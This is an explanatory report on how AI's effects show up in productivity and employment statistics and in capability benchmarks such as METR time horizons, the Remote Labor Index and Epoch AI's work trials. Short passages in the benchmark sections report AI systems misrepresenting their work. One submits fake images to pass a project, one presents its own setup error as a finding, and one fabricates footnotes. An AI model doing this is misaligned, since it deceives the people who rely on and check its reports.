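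The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming offers a check on Claude's estimate that AI cuts the time for a task by 80 percent. At that rate, each hour of use would replace five hours of unaided work and so save four. American workers spend 6.3 of every 100 hours using AI, which would save them about 25 hours, but they report saving 2.2. Workers may not notice some savings, and the survey groups the largest ones into a single top category, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The survey implies a saving of 26 percent, which is probably closer to what an average worker gets from an hour with AI. Claude's estimate may be closer for the part of a well-chosen task that takes place in the chat.

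### Broad use, mostly shallow

A small group of people use AI much more intensively than average savings suggest. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu et al., 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. More than half didn't use AI for work even once a month, while the 9 percent who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The sample came from an opt-in online panel, and claims of saving a full working day each week deserve some scepticism. But even if these workers saved only half as much as they think, they would still account for a large share of the total.

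The differences between industries are just as large. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and 20 percent in hospitality. Gallup found that 44 percent of technology employees used AI daily, as did 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. In the other seven industries, between 8 and 17 percent did.

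AI is therefore widely used, but most workers who use it do so for only a small part of their work. Heavier use is limited to some workers, especially those who write software. Most of the recent growth in hours of use has come from new users. Since late 2024, the share of working hours that Americans spend using generative AI has risen by about half, and the share of workers who use it in a given week has risen by about 40 percent. Workers who use AI now do so for around 16 percent of their working hours, up slightly from about 15 percent in late 2024.

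## Productivity and employment statistics

The time that American workers say AI saves them could raise annual productivity growth by up to about half a percentage point. Official statistics are useful for detecting such a gain because they cover the whole economy and don't rely on guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI. But they also reflect interest rates, the aftermath of the pandemic and everything else that affected output in the same years.

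### A pickup that began before ChatGPT

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity rose by about 1.2 percent that quarter, the fastest quarterly growth since 2020. The release opens with the same growth expressed as an annual rate, 4.9 percent.

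Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew at a 4.3 percent annual rate. But the link is partly arithmetic, because BLS calculates productivity by dividing output by hours. When output grows at 4.9 percent and hours don't change, productivity also grows at 4.9 percent, whatever the cause.

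Labour productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so recent growth is fast only compared with the unusually slow period before it. The faster growth also began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They published in November but did most of the analysis in June, so they could not include the strong third quarter. However, they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

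One possible earlier cause is hiring. Many firms took on more staff than they needed during the pandemic, then had a reason to let staff numbers fall when interest rates rose in 2022. Output per worker then rises even if nobody works differently. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times dates the American upturn to 2022 and finds little sign of one in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. People in those countries can use the same chatbots, so the comparison is evidence against AI as the main cause, though American firms may have adopted AI sooner or reorganised more around it.

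*Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses. These findings are compatible because even a large saving is too small to see in the totals if the tasks make up little of the economy's spending.

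Building AI also raises GDP before anyone uses it. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies estimates that spending on computing equipment, software and data centres supplied 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in American GDP over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese news service's summary of bank research. The figure includes ordinary office laptops. It also includes imported chips, which the national accounts subtract elsewhere, so American production for the AI boom added less than 1.39 points. This spending reflects how much companies expect from AI, but it doesn't measure how much work AI has made cheaper.

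### Yeast and mushrooms

In his 1998 address *A Vision of the Growth Process*, the American economist Arnold Harberger proposed a way to find out whether growth comes from many industries or a few, which the total can't show. He compared the first kind of growth to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise evenly, and the second to mushrooms, which pop up in scattered places. To tell them apart, he ranked industries by how fast their total factor productivity (TFP) grew, then added up their contributions from the fastest to the slowest.

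The table shows two invented economies, each with five industries of equal size.

| | Yeast: growth | Mushrooms: growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 2.4% | 10% |
| Industry B | 2.4% | 3% |
| Industry C | 2.4% | 1% |
| Industry D | 2.4% | 0% |
| Industry E | 2.4% | −2% |
| Whole economy | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Share of growth from industry A | 20% | 83% |

In the mushroom economy, industries A and B together supply 108 percent of the growth, because industry E shrinks. Harberger found that American growth mostly looked like this, and that the leading industries changed from one period to the next. Concentrated growth is therefore normal, and a researcher who finds it in 2026 can treat it as evidence of AI's effect only by showing that it is more concentrated than usual or that AI explains which industries lead.

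Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, came close to running this test in a note of 6 November 2026. According to 财联社, the bank's economists sorted 64 American industries by how exposed their occupations are to AI and put 12 in the top group. Output per worker rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the second quarter. Those 12 industries accounted for 2.0 percentage points of that growth, and the other 52 accounted for 0.4.

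The top group contains 12 of the 64 industries, or 19 percent, but accounts for a larger share of the economy. Its output per worker grew by 6.8 percent and it contributed 2.0 points, which implies a share of roughly 29 percent. That contribution is nearly three times the 0.7 points it would have made if output per worker had grown at the same rate in every industry, so growth was still strongly concentrated. Output per worker grew by 0.8 percent in industries with medium exposure and fell by 0.7 percent in those with low exposure.

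Growth has also become more concentrated. A year earlier, total growth was the same 2.4 percent, but the top group supplied 1.4 points and the rest of the economy 1.0. The rest of the economy's contribution has since fallen by more than half, when it should have risen if AI were already spreading through ordinary work in most industries.

Morgan Stanley's figures have two weaknesses as a Harberger test. They measure output per worker, so they don't account for changes in weekly hours and, unlike TFP, they count the effect of extra machinery as productivity. They also cover single years, and an industry's output can swing in one year for many reasons. Eric Basmajian of EPB Research looked at a longer period, in figures reported by Human Resources Director. He grouped information, professional services and finance, which produce about a quarter of private output. Their output per worker has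 grown by about 5 percent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, annual growth rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent between the same periods.

Weighted by share of output, the three AI-heavy sectors added roughly 0.7 points to yearly growth and the rest of the economy added roughly 0.4. About a third of the acceleration therefore came from industries that use less AI. Basmajian emphasises how narrow the gains are, but the rest of the economy is three times as large as the AI-heavy sectors, so even a small improvement there adds substantially to total growth. That improvement could be an early sign of broad automation, or it could reflect the end of pandemic over-hiring.

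### Industries that sell AI and industries that use it

An industry can be highly exposed to AI because its workers could use it, because it sells AI, or both. The distinction matters for judging how widespread AI's economic gains are. If cloud-computing companies are growing because other firms pay them to run AI models, that growth shows demand for AI but doesn't show that the customers produce more with it.

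中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026), a news article on the Morgan Stanley note, gives figures for individual industries. The last column below is a rough classification that is not from the article.

| Industry | Change in output per worker, year to mid-2026 | Main connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | +27.0% | Sells computing and AI services |
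| Securities and investment | +17.6% | Uses AI, and trades AI companies' shares |
| Publishing, including software | about +9% | Sells and uses AI |
| Computer systems design | about +9% | Sells and uses AI |
| Hospitals | +0.3% | Uses some AI |
| Construction | 0% | Builds data centres |
| Computer manufacturing | −1.1% | Makes AI hardware |
| Legal services | −1.8% | Could use a lot of AI |
| Trucking | −11.4% | Uses little AI |
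| General retail | −11.8% | Uses some AI |

The industries at the top mostly supply the AI boom, through building, sales or trading. A data-centre company with 100 staff, for example, might earn $100 million a year. If it fills a second building with chips, hires ten more people and then earns $200 million a year, its output per worker rises by 82 percent, although everyone does the same job as before. Economists call this increase in equipment per worker capital deepening. It raises labour productivity but hardly changes total factor productivity (TFP).

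Morgan Stanley attributes the national productivity figures to investment in AI rather than to firms reworking their procedures. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, also notes that, across the economy, output per hour has risen steadily while total factor productivity (TFP) has stagnated. If AI were already making ordinary work much more efficient, TFP should be rising too.

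The strongest evidence for that reading comes from industries that could use AI heavily but don't sell it. Much of legal work is reading and writing, yet the legal industry's output stagnated while its employment grew. Securities firms did far better, but a stock-market boom brings them more trades and fees with or without AI. Even supplying the AI boom doesn't guarantee productivity growth. Computer manufacturers' output per worker was growing by 13.0 percent at the end of 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was falling because they kept hiring while output declined.

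The information sector is harder to classify because it contains some of the largest sellers of AI and many of its heaviest users. It includes software, telecommunications, broadcasting and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The bank thinks these may be early gains from AI.

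But the sector's productivity was already growing much faster than the economy's well before generative AI. Since 2010, its output per worker has grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year, compared with 1.22 percent for the economy, or about 6.3 times as fast. The ratio was about the same in the latest year, although the gap in percentage points had nearly doubled.

Some of the recent rise also comes from falling employment. Human Resources Director calculates from official data that the sector's output rose by 35 percent between the end of 2022 and mid-2026 while its employment fell by 10 percent. Output per job therefore rose by 50 percent, with about a quarter of the increase coming from having fewer workers. AI may have allowed the cuts, since the sector employs programmers, who use AI more than almost anyone. The cuts may also reflect technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

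National accountants can't directly tell whether AI's gains come from many small automations or one leap because the American accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis explain. They instead tried to infer AI's effect from each industry's accounts. Their main model finds that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread, so they are weak evidence for either view. If statisticians recorded what each industry spends on AI services and what AI suppliers earn from it, researchers could compare users with similar non-users.

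### Reorganisation that nobody counts

Official data could also miss gains that exist. The best-known reason is the productivity J-curve, which *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Statisticians count a new building as output when a firm has it built, but they don't count the new way of working that a firm needs before it benefits from a new technology.

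Suppose a claims-processing firm has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 worth of services a year. For one year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the work around AI. The ten then return to handling claims, and the 100 staff together process 8 percent more claims a year than before the redesign.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handling claims | 100 | 90 | 100 |
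| Staff redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output that statisticians count | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.8m |
| Value of the redesign, which they don't count | $0 | $1.0m | $0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent during the redesign, but if the redesign is worth what it cost, the staff are producing as much as before. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like the letter J. After the redesign, measured TFP growth is too high. If the redesign has to be replaced after five years and the firm's owners expect a 10 percent return, it costs the firm about $300,000 a year. The efficiency gain is then $500,000, or 5 percent, but measured TFP rises by the full 8 percent because the statistics don't count the redesign as capital.

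The J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a point of growth for a few years, but not a boom. If 1 percent of the country's workers spend their time reorganising firms around AI, measured output is about 1 percent too low, but growth is understated only in the year the effort begins. For growth to be understated by half a point every year, the share of workers on such projects would have to rise by half a point every year, reaching 2.5 percent after five years. American statisticians also count software and research as investment, so only training, management time and similar efforts are missing.

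A second difficulty is that low productivity fits both a firm in the middle of a useful reorganisation and a firm that is wasting money on AI. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the same firms long enough to see whether the gains arrive, as McElheran and colleagues did with American factories and older kinds of AI. Syverson (2026) treats the size and duration of any productivity acceleration from AI as open questions.

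### Better services, free help and noisy figures

Statisticians can also miss a gain because they misjudge prices. Suppose a translator who used to charge $100 for a document uses AI to translate twice as many at $40 each, so yearly revenue falls by 20 percent. If the official price index records the 60 percent price cut, measured real output correctly doubles. If the index treats the cheaper service as a different one and records no price cut, real output appears to fall by 20 percent. Statisticians can miss better quality in the same way, for example when a law firm charges its usual fee for a contract with fewer mistakes.

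GDP mostly excludes home use of AI. If a family asks a free chatbot for help with a tax return and stops paying an accountant $200, the family is better off and GDP is $200 lower, at least until the accountant finds other work. This omission could matter a great deal when assessing living standards, since most messages to ChatGPT's consumer service are unrelated to paid work. It matters less when assessing whether AI is transforming production, because GDP never included unpaid work at home.

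Even a gain that statisticians measure correctly can be too small to stand out. BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent a month later. The same revision raised growth over the full year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point increase is more than half of the largest contribution one could expect from the time workers say AI saves. According to BLS, the second revision of a quarter's growth rate is more than 1.0 point below or 1.3 points above the first estimate in about one case in five, and later annual revisions reach back five years. Related measures can also disagree. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations, which produce much of the same output, rose 5.0 percent over the year.

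Ordinary year-to-year variation in productivity growth is an even larger problem than revisions. Suppose growth typically varies by about 1 percentage point around its average, and AI raises that average by half a point. Chance alone could easily produce such a rise for several years. It would take about 16 years of data for the increase to be twice as large as the likely error. A gain of 0.3 points would take about 44 years, and a gain of 1 point about four. If AI added 2 points a year, one or two years would be enough.

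Researchers can use national totals to rule out a very large effect so far, but not to distinguish a modest gain from none. Comparing industries in the same year removes shocks that hit all of them, so it is the better way to look for small gains, provided that researchers keep sellers of AI separate from users.

### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

If AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people, the effect should eventually appear in employment records, which are more timely and detailed than output figures. Layoffs attract most of the attention. American employers blamed AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported by Human Resources Director. Those cuts equal less than 0.1 percent of American payroll jobs. The counts also rely on employers' stated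 reasons, and citing AI makes a company look better than citing weak sales.

Small effects on employment would mostly show up in hiring rather than layoffs. Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks and replaces the 150 who leave each year. If AI reduces the number of clerks it needs by 3 percent, the company can hire 120 people instead of 150 and dismiss no one. The number of clerks falls by 3 percent, while hiring falls by 20 percent.

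The effect also falls mainly on young workers. Suppose 100 of the company's clerks are under 26, and half of its new hires normally are too. With 30 fewer hires, the company ends the year with 15 fewer young clerks, a drop of 15 percent. The number of older clerks falls by less than 2 percent. This happens even if AI is no better at junior clerks' work than at senior clerks' work.

By the same arithmetic, anything else that slows hiring, such as higher interest rates or a slump in demand, also hurts young people most. To attribute a fall in young people's employment to AI, a researcher therefore has to show that the fall is larger in the occupations where AI can do more of the work.

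### Payroll and register studies

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. In August 2026, they put the gap for young workers at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

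A 19 percent gap is a difference between groups, so it also grows when the comparison group gains jobs, and some of the missing young programmers may be working in other occupations. It therefore doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. A large effect on one group can also make little difference to national employment. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 1 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them is about 0.2 percent of total employment.

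Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) used the government's household survey and a measure of exposure to AI based partly on what people use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. They found signs that young people were starting about 14 percent fewer jobs in those occupations than in 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant. Their method would easily detect a doubling of unemployment in exposed occupations, but it would probably miss graduates who stay at university or take work in a café, because they don't count as unemployed in those occupations.

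The Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard has an advantage over both because it records which workers use AI. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched the answers to official registers of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent. This is strong evidence that chatbots had changed little for employed Danes by 2024. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because the survey didn't reach people who weren't hired. The study also predates today's agents.

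Two studies from late 2026 had different findings on AI and hiring. The Banque de France, the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, as in the example of the clerks. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

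About half of the industries that Morgan Stanley classes as highly exposed to AI are losing jobs, according to 财联社. The bank's economists think AI is probably responsible in data processing and software, where output is growing quickly while job cuts accelerate. Chinese reports on the bank's note differ on credit firms. 智通财经's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026) includes them among the likely cases of AI displacement, while 财联社 mentions the weak property market as a possible cause. Private education is also shrinking, but the economists suspect tighter regulation and a smaller number of young people. They describe displacement as affecting particular industries but not yet the whole economy.

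### Testing the other explanations

Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by comparing several groups at once. The table uses invented figures for the change in employment since 2022.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | −10% | −6% | −4 points |
| Older workers | +2% | +3% | −1 point |

Employment of young people fell 10 percent in exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed ones, so only 4 points of the fall are specific to exposed work. A researcher who looked only at exposed occupations would attribute the whole 10 percent to AI, which is why the Canadian finding about low-exposure jobs matters. Older workers also did 1 point worse in exposed occupations, perhaps because demand for those services was weak, and subtracting that point leaves 3 points specific to young people in exposed work. However, if AI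 also reduced older workers' employment, this last subtraction removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

Higher interest rates are the most serious rival explanation, since they began to rise in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. To account for them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts hiring because borrowing has become expensive, the cut should affect young receptionists and young programmers alike, so the comparison removes its effect. The gap remained, both in this comparison and when they excluded technology firms, which had hired most heavily in the pandemic, and occupations where people can work from home, which firms could more easily have moved abroad.

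These checks make AI a more likely cause, but they don't exclude every alternative. Expensive borrowing, for example, may lead a firm to postpone new software while it still needs a receptionist. The gap also began to open soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms used it for much, so AI probably can't account for the earliest part of the decline. The evidence would be convincing if hiring fell most at the firms that adopted AI most intensively, and only after they adopted it.

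Goldman Sachs has compared AI use and employment across American industries, Human Resources Director reports. Outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more in their daily operations have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, and both links are statistically significant. But struggling industries may also turn to AI to save money, in which case the weakness came first. The bank's estimate of the job shortfall is tiny, with employment in the most exposed industries about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Construction connected with AI added roughly as many jobs.

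Researchers who have reviewed this evidence disagree mainly about young workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), concludes that the overall effect on employment is probably small but that AI may partly explain new graduates' difficulties. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Carollo and colleagues agree more with SIEPR, and see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. This reading is more persuasive because American payroll data and French hiring data show similar results, though the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

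Economic growth may also help explain why employment figures have changed little. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs notes that automation has historically eliminated jobs mostly during downturns. Firms with growing sales can find other work for clerks whose tasks AI has taken over, but they have a reason to lay those clerks off when sales fall. If AI follows the same pattern, employment data from a year of growth like 2026 will understate how much work firms could already do without people.

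## Tests of what AI systems can do

Employment and productivity figures show AI's effect only after firms have changed how they work. Tests of AI systems can give an earlier sign, but they measure what AI can do, which may differ greatly from what firms use it for. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after OpenAI published it, while AI's economic effects remained limited.

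If gains come task by task, the most useful test would cover tasks that firms spend a lot on, measure whether a firm could use the result, and count the time people spend checking it. No current test does all of this.

### How long a task can AI finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Researchers time skilled people on each task, then have the AI attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

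The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A firm can't simply hand over 27-hour tasks to such a model, because half the attempts would fail. The table uses a simplified curve, in which the success rate equals the horizon divided by the sum of the horizon and the task's length.

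| Success rate the firm needs | Longest suitable task with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours |
| 95% | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

A firm that can check results cheaply may accept a 50 percent success rate, but one that wants to leave the work unchecked needs a rate closer to 99 percent. Longer horizons can therefore matter even for short tasks. On this curve, raising the horizon from 5 to 27 hours cuts the failure rate on a 15-minute task from one in 21 to one in 109.

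Real work doesn't seem to follow this curve. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90 percent of three-hour tasks. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete only 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

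These figures suggest that success falls only from 80 to 46 percent when tasks become about 15 times as long, so much of the failure must have causes other than length. An agent may lack information that only colleagues have, or the instructions may be vague. Some research tasks may also be impossible, which would make Naam's comparison too harsh. If nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

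METR's main figures come largely from software work. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. Anson Ho of Epoch AI saw this problem when he asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

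Models also do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

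Better measurements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has often had to guess how long humans would need for long tasks instead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

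### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients have paid for. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished product. Three people compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if most of them think its work is at least as good. Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the index, calls the share of projects passed the automation rate.

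The best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. This progress is much faster than any economic statistic shows, but it doesn't come only from better models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, explains that the agents now had a second AI that inspected their work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

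According to the same report, the results are hard to check. The Center for AI Safety, the other organisation behind the index, tried using AI judges, but the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

These costs affect how much a client gains from a higher automation rate. The projects are worth about $600 on average. Suppose an AI attempt costs $150, checking it takes $60 worth of the client's time, and the client hires a freelancer for $600 whenever the AI fails.

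| Automation rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring a freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $795 | 33% more |
| 16.1% | $713 | 19% more |
| 41.3% | $562 | 6% less |

The client has no reason to try AI until the automation rate reaches 35 percent. At a rate of 41.3 percent, the client saves only 6 percent, because most attempts still fail. A client who knew in advance which projects AI could complete would save about 27 percent, so a test that helped people predict this could be worth more than a somewhat better model.

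The index leaves out customer service, project management and anything else that requires live contact with people, as UNU's *Beyond the Hype* notes. It also covers little work that depends on knowing a firm well, since clients tend to give freelancers projects that a stranger can do from a written brief. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean AI could do an entire digital job.

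The July results also showed that projects aren't reliably harder for AI when they take people longer. So although METR's time horizon works fairly well for software, forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do an animator's or an architect's work.

### Work from inside one organisation

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judges the results as it would judge an employee's. This covers more of the context inside an organisation than the other two tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria in October, but the staff would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

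Some of the mistakes were easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. To catch this, a reviewer has to understand the experiment well enough to question its setup, which may take nearly as long as running it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. None of the six met the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's own tasks, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

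The October test's score leaves out one of AI's clearest successes, a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unready, even as the organisation uses it more.

Epoch AI is also a small research organisation whose work is unlike that of most firms. None of the three tests includes physical work or weights its tasks by how much the economy spends on them. A 10-point gain could therefore come from bookkeeping, which employs people in almost every industry, or from a rare kind of animation.

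Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think test tasks should not be chosen by their share of GDP. They argue that the best models matter most in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and that many ordinary tasks already can't justify the price of a leading model. This is a good reason to test the best models on difficult work. For ordinary work, it suggests measuring the price of the cheapest model that does the task well enough.

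### How scores and workflows can diverge

Suppose a test contains 100 tasks from 20 workflows with five steps each. AI can run a workflow without a person only if it can do all five steps.

| What AI can do | Test score | Workflows AI can run alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps in every workflow | 40% | 0 of 20 |
| Four steps in every workflow | 80% | 0 of 20 |
| All five steps in 15 workflows, four in the others | 95% | 15 of 20 |

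After the score rises by 40 points, every workflow still needs a person, but after it rises by another 15, three quarters of them no longer do. The first rise may still save a lot of time if a person can easily do the missing step, but it won't if they first have to read everything the AI did.

A much smaller rise in the score can have a larger effect. Suppose AI can't do one step that all 20 workflows share, such as entering figures in the firm's accounting software, and the test includes that step only once, so it has 81 tasks instead of 100. When AI learns that step, its score goes from 98.8 to 100 percent, and it can run all 20 workflows.

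In Epoch AI's trial, the best score rose from 65 to 82 percent between two rounds within a month, but staff still could not use any of the work without fixing it. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, this may be a real example of a large rise in scores with little practical effect.

### The trouble with a single milestone

Many people look for a single moment when AI becomes "general" or passes some other threshold. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. An accounts office might start saving time with AI years before this milestone and still employ clerks years after it.

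A pass mark can also hide how often AI succeeds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't include a success rate, so OpenAI could meet it even though its agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks two months later.

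People who expect a leap still need a milestone for AI research, because the speed of the feedback loop depends on how much of the research people must do. By Amdahl's law, research can reach at most ten times its original speed if people must do a tenth of it, and a hundred times if they must do a hundredth. A test that shows when AI can do the last few research tasks would therefore be valuable even if we could learn nothing about payroll from it.

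An average score is a poor test of this. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. METR's judgement tasks are closer to what is needed, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That milestone would be more informative if the company said in advance which decisions the system must make without help and how often it must get them right.

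### Counting the work AI does

For broad automation, measuring how much work AI does is more useful than waiting for a milestone. One measure is the share of task instances that people do with AI. In the accounts office described earlier, this share is 20 percent, or 40 of the original 200 weekly hours.

Another measure is the share of work that AI does unchecked. Clerks check every invoice match but none of the software's bank reconciliations, which used to take 10 hours a week, so this share is 5 percent. If the invoice tool improved enough that clerks needed to check only one match in ten, the unchecked share would rise to 18.5 percent, and the time spent checking matches would fall from 20 hours a week to 2. A survey of AI adoption would not show this change, because clerks would still use AI for 20 percent of the work.

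Firms could collect both figures from their own software. AI companies can't, because records such as the Anthropic Economic Index end when the model replies. The unchecked share can mislead, because it also rises when people get careless. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. So a firm should also audit a random sample of the unchecked work. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 invoice matches, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

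### How much work must stay human?

The long-run limit depends on the smallest share of work that people have to do themselves. If that share is a quarter, the same people can produce at most four times as much.

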